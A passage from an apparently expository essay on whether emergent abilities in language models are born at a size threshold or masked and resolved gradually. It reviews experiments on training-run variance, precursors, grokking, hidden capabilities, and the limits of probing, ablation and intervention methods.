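$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max_i L_i(x)$$

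Here $X$ is the set of test examples and $L_i(x)$ is the loss on token $i$ of example $x$. The two clusters remained for addition, but the failed runs were more spread out for counting.

The experiment concerns the ability to count or add on problems longer than those seen in training. One-layer counting models were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but all of them failed at length 60. A failed run may have learned a method that depends on the length, so it would be misleading to say that it can't count.

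Zhao and colleagues also looked for the smallest model that could learn the longer addition problems. Highly successful runs suddenly appeared at three layers and, in a separate comparison, at two attention heads per layer. They call this the minimum capacity for the task, and it was well below the size at which success became the most common outcome. Someone who trained only one model at each size could easily put the threshold far too high.

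A minimum capacity is the closest thing in these experiments to the fixed threshold of the birth account. It is still an estimate, because a limited number of runs can't distinguish a very small chance of learning a task from no chance. If none of 200 runs succeeds, the true chance could still be about 1.5%. The one-layer counting result is stronger evidence than a count of failures alone, because making the models wider didn't help. It also resembles induction heads, for which one layer is too few at any width.

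### How a gradual change produces a jump

Suppose that a failed run scores 5%, a successful run scores 90%, and the chance of success rises steadily over five model sizes:

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score of many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 31% | 5% |
| 3 | 45% | 43% | 5% |
| 4 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 5 (largest) | 80% | 73% | 90% |

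The average rises gradually, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90% once success becomes more likely than failure. If a researcher trains one model of each size, there is a 47% chance that the results will show a single jump from failure to success, which could come at any of the four steps between sizes. In about half of cases, at least one larger model will fail after a smaller one has succeeded.

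Zhao and colleagues found this kind of variation on the counting task when they compared scores across model sizes for each of 250 seeds. The scores jumped suddenly for one seed and followed a nearly straight line for another. Sharing a seed doesn't link models of different sizes, because the same number generates unrelated starting parameters in a larger network. For addition, the share of successful runs and their average score both improved gradually over most of the range of model sizes, even where the most common score jumped.

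Larger models aren't always more likely to learn an ability. When Zhao and colleagues made counting models wider without adding layers, the average score fell and then rose. Wider models scored higher when they succeeded, but fewer runs succeeded in the middle of the range. This is a problem for any account in which crossing a certain size guarantees the ability.

### Two rules for forming a question

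A third experiment shows that a failed run may have learned something else. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using 80 seeds for each setup. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and an incorrect one, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Either rule turns "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

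The test used sentences on which the rules disagree. The correct rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the other turns it into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A model scores 100% if it always follows the correct rule and 0% if it always follows the other.

The models also trained on statements they only had to copy, and the researchers varied the share of these whose structure favoured the correct rule. When the share was 90%, three-layer models scored around 70%, and few reached 100%. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The split also appeared in the loss, so it didn't depend on marking answers as right or wrong.

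The zeros are more informative here than on an ordinary test because the models consistently applied a rule of their own. A model that rarely managed to form a question would make many kinds of errors. It is therefore unlikely that these models were close to succeeding and that a finer test would have shown it. A weak version of the correct rule could still have been present in the network but overridden by a stronger rule.

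The smaller models don't fit the birth account well either. They got most of the questions right, though a simple threshold would predict failure. Zhao and colleagues think three layers are too few to learn either rule systematically. If so, added size made the models more consistent, including some that became consistently wrong. The training text also affected which rule the six-layer models learned, but in some runs they learned the wrong one even when all the copied statements had the helpful structure.

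### Reading a multiple-choice question

Training hundreds of larger language models from scratch would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Alibaba's trained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the whole model on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They repeated this with different random values as a substitute for training separate models.

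For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, they made 80 such runs with each mixture:

| Share of MMLU questions in the training mixture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| More than 20% | Around 25% or more in every run |

Guessing scores 25% on average, so ignorance of the subject can't explain a score near zero. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low cluster to models failing to reliably produce an answer in a valid format. The models in the high cluster did produce valid answers reliably, but only a score clearly above 25% shows that a model could also use some of its knowledge.

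The experiment is therefore better evidence of masking than of the birth of the knowledge that MMLU is meant to test. Most of the original network was intact when the new training began, including whatever knowledge the earlier layers held. The new training had to reconnect that knowledge to an output, and in some runs the model didn't even learn to name an option. The ability to use the answer format may have formed in some runs and not others, but that is a much simpler ability than answering exam questions.

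The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss, and a statistical test confirmed it for the 10% mixture ($p < 0.001$). But a high loss doesn't show that a model hasn't learned the answer, because any model that gives little probability to all four options will have a high loss on the correct one. Comparing only the probabilities of the four options would remove much of the format demand, as Hu and Frank's easier tests did.

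With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter model always scored around 25% or better, while the smaller model's scores split into two clusters. Some of the larger model's greater reliability may have come from extra training, since it went through the training data five times and the smaller model only twice. The larger model's scores also split into clusters when the mixture contained fewer MMLU questions, so size did not eliminate the variation.

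### Present or absent, one run at a time

These experiments suggest a third position. Zhao and colleagues argue that each trained model either has an ability or lacks it, but that no fixed size separates the models that have it from those that don't. Above a minimum capacity, larger models are usually more likely to acquire the ability. The birth account can then be right that a particular failed run lacks the ability, but wrong that a general size threshold determines which models have it.

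This position concerns the probability that a training run forms the mechanism, whereas the resolution account concerns the probability that a given model answers correctly on each attempt. Suppose ten small models from different training runs have an average success rate of 10%. Each might answer correctly one time in ten, which would fit the resolution account, or one might always be right while the other nine always fail. The average is the same in both cases, but more sampling would reveal rare successes in all ten models in the first case and no successes in nine of them in the second.

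Variation between training runs also changes how to read comparisons of published models, which usually include one run at each size. According to the lay summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, we can't tell from a single model what models of its size can do. Some cases in which a smaller model outperformed a larger one, such as those Wei and colleagues collected, could be partly due to luck in training as well as differences in data and design.

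Random variation is also a problem for the view that training loss determines when an ability appears. According to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, Pythia runs of the same size had similar training losses but differed greatly in what they could do. Du and colleagues may still be right that scores on broad exams follow the loss, since an exam averages over many abilities, but two models with the same loss can evidently differ on one narrow ability.

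Some of the evidence doesn't fit the claim that each model either clearly has an ability or clearly lacks it. The three-layer grammar models were right about 70% of the time, and some Pythia models could copy on one prompt but not on another. A low score also doesn't prove that a failed run has no trace of the mechanism. The claim is most convincing for addition, where the runs form distinct clusters even on a smooth measure, and for the grammar models that consistently follow the wrong rule.

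It is also unclear how far the results extend to larger models and harder tasks. Baherwani and colleagues studied simple abilities in models below one billion parameters, and the addition, counting and grammar models had no more than 12 layers. With more heads and more training, nearly all runs of a very large model might learn the same simple abilities but still differ on harder ones. Training such a model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so researchers can't yet check this as they did for addition.

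## Parts of a capability that exist before the whole

In the Pythia experiments, a checkpoint that failed at repetition could already collect a token's identity and turn it into a prediction. It lacked only the attention pattern that selected the right token. A model in this state has precursors, which are parts of a mechanism that exist before the whole works. Supporters of the resolution account can point to these precursors, while supporters of the birth account can point to the missing attention pattern.

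### Success as a product of parts

Suppose a task needs $k$ parts, each of which works with probability $q$ on any attempt, and that one part's failure makes the others no more or less likely to fail. The answer is right only if every part works, so

$$P(\text{success}) = q^k$$

If a task needs four parts and each works half the time, independently of the others, a model succeeds on 6% of attempts. If each works 90% of the time, it succeeds on 66%. Making each part 1.8 times as reliable therefore makes success about ten times as common.

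This is the same formula as $p^L$, the chance of getting all $L$ tokens of an answer right. Four internal parts and a four-token answer therefore produce identical curves, so we can't tell from a steep rise in scores which one caused it.

The curve also doesn't show whether parts are unreliable or missing. One model might have four parts that each work independently half the time. Another might have three perfect parts but lack the fourth, so it has to guess among 16 options at the last step. If we ignore the first model's lucky guesses, both succeed 6.25% of the time. The resolution account fits the first model, and the birth account fits the second.

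As with the tokens of an answer, the rule holds only if the parts fail independently. Researchers can't tell how the parts behave from scores alone, so they have to measure each part separately. This is easiest in small artificial tasks where they know what the parts are.

### Drawing a small blue triangle

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Each prompt was a code for a shape (circle or triangle), a colour (red or blue) and a size (large or small). They trained the models on four of the eight combinations, then prompted them for the other four. The hardest was a small blue triangle, which differed from every training combination in at least two properties.

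By the fourth epoch, or pass through the training data, the images had roughly the right shapes and sizes. They remained mostly red, the most common colour in training, until about epoch 10. Around epoch 20, the model began to use blue correctly in combinations that differed from a training example in one property. Around epoch 40, it suddenly began to draw small blue triangles.

Okawa and colleagues scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that three classifiers gave to the requested shape, colour and size. This score rose abruptly, while an average of the three probabilities rose smoothly. They attribute the jump to the multiplication, but this explains only part of it. Once shape and size are nearly always right, the product depends almost entirely on the colour probability. The model didn't learn colour until late in training, so most of what needs explaining is why it learned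 colour so late.

Between epochs 20 and 40, the model could draw blue shapes and get the shape and size of a small triangle right, but it couldn't draw a small blue triangle. Its images suggest that it had learned the parts but not how to combine them, though images alone can't show whether the network already represented the combination internally and failed to use it.

Okawa and colleagues also offer a simple model of how such abilities form. Each of $n$ basic abilities has a chance $p$ of being learned at each training step, and the model never forgets one it has learned. The chance that it has all of them by step $t$ is

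$$P(n) = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.01, a single ability has a 90% chance of being in place by step 230, and four abilities have a 90% chance of all being in place by step 364. This is the product rule again, but $q$ is now the probability that a part exists rather than the probability that an existing part works, so the same mathematics can also describe the birth of a capability.

### Combinations of skills in language

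Training can't cover every combination of skills a language model might need. With 10,000 basic skills, there are more than 400 trillion sets of four. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that a model that handles even a tenth of these sets must have learned to combine skills in ways it never saw in training.

"A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models" assumes that each passage of text requires several randomly chosen skills, and that multiple-choice questions test whether a model understands the passage. A model's competence on a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly on passages that need that skill, and its competence on a pair of skills is the share it answers correctly on passages that need both. Based on published scaling laws, the paper also assumes that ten times the parameters and data roughly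 halves the excess loss, which is the loss above the minimum set by the unpredictability of language.

From this they prove that if a model is guaranteed a certain level of competence on single skills, a model ten times larger is guaranteed the same level on pairs, and one ten times larger again is guaranteed it on sets of four. The product rule, which assumes that skills fail independently, helps show why. A model that is right 90% of the time on each skill is right 81% of the time on pairs. Halving its errors on each skill raises its accuracy to 95% on single skills and about 90% on pairs. Halving them again raises its accuracy on sets of four to about 90%. The proof itself doesn't require independence.

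In this theory, competence on combinations of skills improves gradually, which fits the resolution account. But Arora and Goyal take the scaling laws as given and don't look inside any model. When a model makes a comprehension error on a passage, they count it against every skill the passage needs, even if only one skill caused it. This makes their guarantees conservative, but it also means the theory can't distinguish a weak skill from a missing one. The guarantees cover most combinations but not all, so a model could lack a particular combination entirely.

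*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) represents skills as points in a network. In this account, a model can do a task that combines several skills only if a path links every pair of them, so it could have all the skills the task needs and still fail. Under this definition, the ability to combine skills appears abruptly, as at a phase transition.

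### Progress that accuracy cannot show

In some tasks, a partly correct method does no better than guessing. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to read a string of random bits and decide whether the number of 1s among a few particular bits was odd or even. The networks had to discover which bits mattered. If three bits matter, a network that has found only two is still right only half the time, because the third changes the answer half the time.

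On almost every design Barak and colleagues tried, the error stayed near 50% for most of training and then fell quickly. When they measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values, they found steady progress during the plateau that did not occur when they trained a network on noise. They also found evidence against the explanation that training searches at random until it finds the right bits. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but they saw no success near the start in a million runs. The time a network took also depended mostly on its starting weights, and much less on which examples it saw.

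A simplified network shows how steady training can produce such a sudden result. It divides the input into $k$ groups, each containing one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the sums together. The push that training gives to one relevant weight is proportional to the product of the other relevant weights. If they all start equal, their common value $w$ grows as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{k-1}$$

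With three relevant bits, the first tenfold increase in $w$ takes ten times as long as the next. Each part grows slowly while the others are weak, then they all speed up together. Barak and colleagues prove that, for long inputs, this network's error is at least 49% for nearly all of its training.

The growth of the relevant weights during the plateau shows that a mechanism for the task is forming, not that the network can already do the task. This growth is much better evidence of progress than a slight advantage over chance. If all its weights start out equal, the simplified network does very slightly better than chance before any training, whichever bits matter. A test with a million questions might distinguish an error of 49.9% from one of 50%, but the difference wouldn't show that the network had learned anything.

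The transformers that Gopalani and Hu trained to add neighbouring numbers made similar progress. The share of attention on the relevant inputs rose from near zero to about 0.8 during training, rising markedly between steps 50 and 150, when the loss hardly moved. A model they trained to add numbers of up to four digits learned early on whether the sum had an extra leading 1, while it still got other digits wrong.

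During the plateau in the neighbouring-numbers task, the model also tended to repeat one token, and its internal states at different positions in the answer became nearly identical. Even a large sample of its outputs would therefore have shown little sign that its attention was improving.

Gopalani and Hu saw the same repetition and near-identical states early in the training of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the average similarity between states was about 0.93 at step 150, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction, and fell to 0.43 by step 600. This shows that large models go through a similar phase at the very start of training. Gopalani and Hu did not measure attention progress in these models, so their results don't show that a later plateau on a particular ability hides the same kind of progress.

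### Delayed generalisation in modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed account of a mechanism forming before a model's accuracy on unseen data improves. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around as they would on a clock with 113 hours. The model saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of them right, but it did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

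By examining the finished network, Nanda and colleagues worked out its method. It turns each number into an angle. At what they call frequency 14, for example, adding 1 turns the angle by 14/113 of a full circle. The network uses standard trigonometric identities to combine the angles of $a$ and $b$ into the angle of their sum, then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

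where $k$ is the frequency. The score is highest when $c$ is correct. An answer that is off by 8 scores almost as well at frequency 14, because 8 × 14 is 112, only one short of a full circle. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores close to −1. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies, and only the correct answer does well on all of them. When Nanda and colleagues removed these frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing everything else slightly improved it.

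They then computed two losses at each earlier checkpoint. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the model's output. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and tested the model on its training pairs.

| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls on training pairs, stays high on unseen pairs | Stays high | Falls |
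| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat on both | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly on unseen pairs | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The excluded loss rises in the middle phase because the model increasingly relies on the five frequencies, even for pairs it had already memorised. Nanda and colleagues link the change to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay pushes the model towards it and eventually removes the memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps only during this removal.

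Whether the ability was "already there" depends on the epoch. At epoch 1,000, neither measure detects the method. By epoch 9,400, the network contains a working mechanism, but the memorised answers still hide its effect, much as an awkward question format can mask an ability. The mechanism grows gradually between those epochs, with no obvious moment of birth. Relying on test accuracy alone would date the ability thousands of epochs too late, though it would also be wrong to say that the network had it from the start.

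However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, notes that researchers typically derive these measures from a finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues, for example, needed to know which five frequencies to keep, and they say they can't yet predict when a jump will come. A small model that never learns a task has no finished mechanism from which to derive a measure. Researchers could borrow one from a larger model, but it would miss any progress the small model made towards a different method.

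The long delay also depends on training repeatedly on limited data. When Nanda and colleagues gave the network enough examples, its performance on training pairs and unseen pairs improved sharply at the same time. Large language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times, so memorised answers may hide their abilities less often.

### A concept that ordinary prompts cannot reach

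Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a clearer gap between having an ability and showing it. They trained diffusion models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs produced them almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did.

The researchers also tried two ways of eliciting the ability from earlier checkpoints. In one, they added or subtracted the component of the model's activations representing a concept such as blue. In the other, which they call overprompting, they left the network unchanged and exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Both methods began producing small blue circles at about step 6,000 in all five runs.

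To find out what the model was still learning after step 6,000, Park and colleagues took the prompt-processing module from a final checkpoint that responded to ordinary prompts and put it into earlier checkpoints. The earlier checkpoints then produced the right images from ordinary prompts, starting at about the point where the other methods began to work. The rest of the network was apparently ready by then, and the remaining training mainly taught the model to connect the prompt to it.

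This strongly supports the resolution account for the period between the two dates. Overprompting changes only the input, so on Harding and Sharadin's analysis it is a change in background conditions, and a model that reliably succeeds with overprompting has the ability. Overprompting also reveals little of the answer, since a stronger request for blue doesn't tell the model how to draw a small blue circle. Swapping in the later module is weaker evidence on its own because it changes the model itself.

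The same experiment supports the birth account for the period before step 6,000. Park and colleagues believe that the ability forms suddenly, even inside the network, and contrast this with the gradual growth that Nanda and colleagues observed. They also claim that no way of prompting would have worked earlier, but the failure of a few methods can't establish that. Still, different methods began to work at the same time in every run, which suggests that something in the network had changed.

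A model may also have an ability that ordinary prompts never elicit. Park and colleagues trained a model on photographs of celebrities and asked it for women wearing hats, a combination missing from the training data. Interventions on the model's activations began to work at around 500,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts still failed after two million, so testing the final model only with such prompts would have missed the ability.

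### Whether having the parts is enough

Precursors arguably support the resolution account because scores in these experiments jump long after the relevant changes begin inside the network. If small models already have some parts of an ability and large models only add the rest, it seems arbitrary to say that the ability first exists when the last part is added.

A model that can copy a token from earlier in a passage can't necessarily do all the many language tasks that involve copying, but this argument implies that it can. Under the product rule, a missing part has a $q$ of zero, so the product is zero however reliable the other parts are. If the parts have to be connected, the connection counts as one of them.

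A model can also have the parts of a capability in a form it can't combine. In another experiment, Okawa and colleagues trained a model on combinations that included every shape, colour and size but didn't let it separate these properties. It drew small triangles when they asked for small circles. Fine-tuning on one missing combination didn't correct this, and fine-tuning on others overwrote what the model had learned. Someone who only listed what the model could draw would have overestimated how close it was to drawing the rest.

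A better way to judge whether a model already has an ability is by how much a researcher has to supply to make it succeed. Park and colleagues supplied only a more emphatic request, so it is reasonable to say their model already had the ability. Nanda and colleagues got better answers by deleting everything outside the five frequencies, which added nothing to the model but required knowing the method it would eventually learn. The patched attention patterns in Pythia supplied the location of the answer, and finding it may be much of the task. A network that has found two of three relevant bits needs someone to supply the third, so it doesn't have the ability yet.

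Most of this evidence comes from networks at different points in training, and a small model may not stop at a stage that a large one passes through. Barak and colleagues also varied the width of their networks. Adding neurons at first shortened the time needed to learn a three-bit rule, but the benefit levelled off. Networks with only one or two neurons of the standard kind can't compute the rule exactly, so Barak and colleagues counted them as successful if they reached 55% accuracy. A network has to use all three relevant bits to beat chance on this task, so a one- or two-neuron network that reached 55% would have found every input it needs, despite being too small ever to get every answer right.

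## What each account predicts about the internals of smaller models

A small model that scores zero could be in any of four states. On the resolution account, it has the whole mechanism but uses it unreliably, or something about the test masks a mechanism that works well. On the birth account, it has only precursors of the mechanism, or nothing relevant. All four states produce the same score, but the model's internals should differ between them.

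### Four small models with the same score

In the Pythia repetition task, a model has to copy the 9 that followed an earlier 8, but a model that had only learned to count would also answer 9. Replacing the first 9 with a 4 distinguishes the two methods, because a copying model should then give more probability to 4, while a counting model should still favour 9.

Suppose a small model has the right attention heads, but its copy head puts only slightly more attention on the correct token than on the others. The replacement might raise the probability of 4 from 0.01 to 0.02. Accuracy would stay at zero, since 4 would still not be the most probable answer. Researchers can test whether the copy head causes the rise by ablating it, which means removing its contribution to the network and seeing how the output changes. If it does, the probability should fall back to 0.01. A drop of one percentage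 point is easy to overlook, so it helps to measure the log probability, which falls by 0.69 when the probability halves.

A faint attention pattern is also easy to overlook. Uniform attention over 20 tokens gives each token 5%, and a head that gives the right one 7% looks much the same on a plot. Baherwani and colleagues describe two heads that went from roughly uniform attention to clear previous-token and copy patterns as the model learned the task. Those patterns could have been either missing or very weak beforehand.

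If the test masks the mechanism, these signs may appear only when a tester removes the extra demand, such as a limit on the length of the answer. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gave two small models between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens to solve maths problems. Excluding problems a model could solve quickly, Mistral's Ministral-3 solved none with the shortest limit and 79% with the longest, while Google's Gemma-4 stayed at 10 to 12%. The short limit had masked an ability in Ministral-3, but Gemma-4 was failing for some other reason.

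A model with only precursors should respond differently to ablation. In the Pythia checkpoints that lacked only the right attention pattern, ablating the other parts should barely change the probability of the right answer. Once a researcher supplies the missing pattern and that probability rises, ablating the same parts should undo the increase.

The table lists the predictions. An "informed guess" uses information available to a model that lacks the ability, such as which tokens have already appeared in the prompt.

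| Measurement in the small model | Whole mechanism, used unreliably | Masked mechanism | Precursors only | Nothing relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | Low, but higher than an informed guess | Low on the ordinary test, high on an easier one | Close to an informed guess on both tests | Close to an informed guess on both tests |
| Probe accuracy | Above control probes for the steps and the answer | Above control probes, perhaps only on the easier test | Above control probes for some steps | No better than control probes |
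| Attention patterns | Complete but faint, or present on only some items | Complete on the easier test | At least one needed pattern or connection missing | Unrelated to the task |
| Effect of ablating the parts involved | Correct answer becomes less likely | Correct answer becomes less likely on the easier test | Little effect until someone supplies the missing part | Same as ablating random parts |
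| Item-by-item link with later success | Positive, if failures depend on the item | Positive for results on the easier test | Possible, where later success depends on existing parts | None beyond shared difficulty and training data |

A masked mechanism and a set of precursors can produce the same results on the ordinary test, so a study that uses only one prompt format may not distinguish between the accounts. It is also hard to establish that a smaller model contains nothing relevant, because that claim rests on failed searches. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that if every probe researchers try fails, they have "strong (though defeasible) evidence" that the information is absent.

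### When a signal in the small model predicts later success

Suppose researchers find an internal signal of the right answer in the small model on 100 of 200 items. It might be a copy head that attends most to the correct token. A larger model solves 90 of those 100 items and 30 of the other 100. For two yes-or-no quantities like these, the correlation is

$$r = (p_1-p_0)\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{y(1-y)}}$$

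where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the larger model's success rates with and without the signal, $s$ is the share of items with the signal, and $y$ is the share the larger model solves. Here, $r = 0.6\sqrt{0.25/0.24} \approx 0.61$.

A signal in the small model that predicts which items the larger model solves seems to be good evidence that the small model has an early version of the larger model's mechanism. But the signal could also predict success because both are more common on easy items. Suppose 100 items are easy and 100 are hard, and the signal occurs on 80% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones. If the larger model solves 90% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, whether or not the small model has the signal, it will solve 78% of the items with the signal and 42% of those without it.

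| Items | Solved, with the signal | Solved, without the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Hard | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
| All | 78 of 100 | 42 of 100 |

The correlation across all items is still 0.37, but it is zero within the easy items and within the hard items. The larger model could have acquired an entirely new mechanism that happens to work better on easy items.

A raw correlation therefore doesn't refute the birth account. Even a correlation that remains after controlling for difficulty could come from precursors, if the larger model does best on items for which the smaller model already has some of the parts.

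A missing correlation doesn't refute the resolution account either. If the larger model solves 99% of items with the signal and 97% of those without, the correlation is only 0.07, because there are few failures to predict. The small model might also have the mechanism on every item and fail at random, and then the signal wouldn't distinguish between items.

Controlling for difficulty can remove real evidence. Suppose a small model and a larger one add by the same method, which tends to fail when a sum needs several carries. The number of carries would then affect both the small model's signal and the larger model's success. If researchers compared only sums with the same number of carries, the correlation between the two could disappear, even though the shared method produced it.

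Bulut found a similar problem in research that uses a model's internal states to predict whether its answer will be correct. These studies often report AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Bulut closely reconstructed a published predictor that used only the first four tokens of a model's reasoning, and it scored 0.849 across problems. When he compared attempts at the same problem, it scored 0.496. The predictor had apparently learned which problems were hard, but nothing detectable about how an attempt was going.

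Difficulty doesn't always explain all of the signal in a model's internal states. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a logic task, some of the signal remained when the question was the same. Leaving difficulty out of the baseline made the contribution of internal states look about three times as large, though the estimation method also changed.

A small model's internal state on a given prompt stays the same however often a larger model attempts the problem, so researchers can't use it to tell the larger model's successes on that problem from its failures. They have to compare different problems of similar difficulty, which requires a good measure of difficulty. Human ratings may not be enough. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that probes could read both human difficulty and a model's own success rate from its activations, but that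 the two diverged as the model reasoned for longer.

### Shared text and general ability

Models of different sizes often train on the same text. If a sum and its answer appear many times in that text, a small model may partly memorise the answer and a large one may memorise it fully. The small model's signal would then predict the large model's success even if neither could add.

Similar training may help explain why different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset, versus 13% expected by chance. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that errors on numerical estimates had an average correlation of 0.83 between pairs of models, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values.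 Errors were not detectably more similar between models from the same family. These correlations are at least as large as the 0.61 in the example, so a correlation of that size is not by itself a sign of a shared mechanism.

One model's activations can also help predict another model's success. *LLM Router* (2026) uses this to decide which model should answer a question, and can predict the success of models whose internals are not public. The model that supplies the activations needs to represent what makes a question hard, which is different from being able to answer it.

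General ability causes a similar problem when researchers compare tasks or training runs. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters learned tasks in a fairly consistent order, even across model families and training data. A small model is therefore likely to show early progress on the tasks that larger models learn first, whether or not they use the same mechanism.

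A few bad training runs can strongly affect comparisons across runs. The additional Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues used come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in training loss and unusual accuracy on several tasks. Including such runs could make an internal signal appear to predict a particular ability when poor training had affected both.

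### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe can succeed because it has learned the task from its own training examples. If a small model's activations record the two numbers in a sum, a powerful enough probe with enough examples could learn to add them. Its success would show that the activations contained the numbers, but a researcher could mistake it for evidence that the model had added them.

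Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

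| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes did equally well on parts of speech, but the one with a hidden layer was much better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Low selectivity doesn't prove that the information is absent, however. *Probing via Prompting* also questions whether control accuracy reflects only the probe. Control accuracy also depends on how easily individual words can be identified from the activations.

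Another check is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) did this with a network that designs molecules. When predicting how drug-like a molecule was, the probe scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, so it revealed almost nothing about what the network had learned in training. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), which studied a transformer that follows chains of links, probes on an untrained model stayed within 0.008 of chance, and probes trained on shuffled labels also did poorly. These results make it much more likely that the successful probes had found something the model had learned.

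### Information a model encodes but does not use

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available, and a model might have acquired it for some other purpose. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence followed from another. They used only past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes of the simplest model still identified the tense of new sentences with about 82% accuracy, almost exactly the same as when the model was trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from word representations that the models had inherited from earlier training.

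In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a given kind of information by removing it from the activations and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. To remove the information, they trained a linear probe, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until new probes did no better than always choosing the most common label.

A probe could identify the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, but removing this information left word-prediction accuracy at about 94%. Removing part-of-speech information reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 90%. Across the six kinds of information tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal.

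Whether a model appears to use information can depend on where researchers look. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about the ends of phrases did slightly more damage than removing random directions. Information that seems unused in one layer may have been used in an earlier one.

A weak effect from ablation is inconclusive because a model may store the same information in several places. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) suggests that this redundancy explains why some interventions surprisingly fail to affect behaviour. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends training a new probe after the ablation to check that the information is gone. In a small model, a weak effect alone can't distinguish unused precursors from a working mechanism with backup parts.

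Interventions can also produce false positives. One common test changes an intermediate value in a model's internal state and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. This requires a map between the model's activations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any network appear to follow almost any algorithm. On the task of working out who received something, such maps matched an algorithm perfectly even to language models with random parameters. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task.

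That would be a serious error in this dispute, because a small model with no relevant structure would appear to have the whole mechanism. Researchers can guard against it by using simple maps and trying the same procedure on untrained models. As further controls for patching, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches an equal number of random heads, and patches the chosen heads with activations from a prompt that has the same rule but different tokens.

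### Later checkpoints, fine-tuned models and larger models

What counts as a match also depends on which model researchers compare with the small one.

| Comparison | If the small model has the whole mechanism | If it has only precursors |
|---|---|---|
| A later checkpoint of the same run | Existing parts become stronger or more reliable | A missing part or connection forms |
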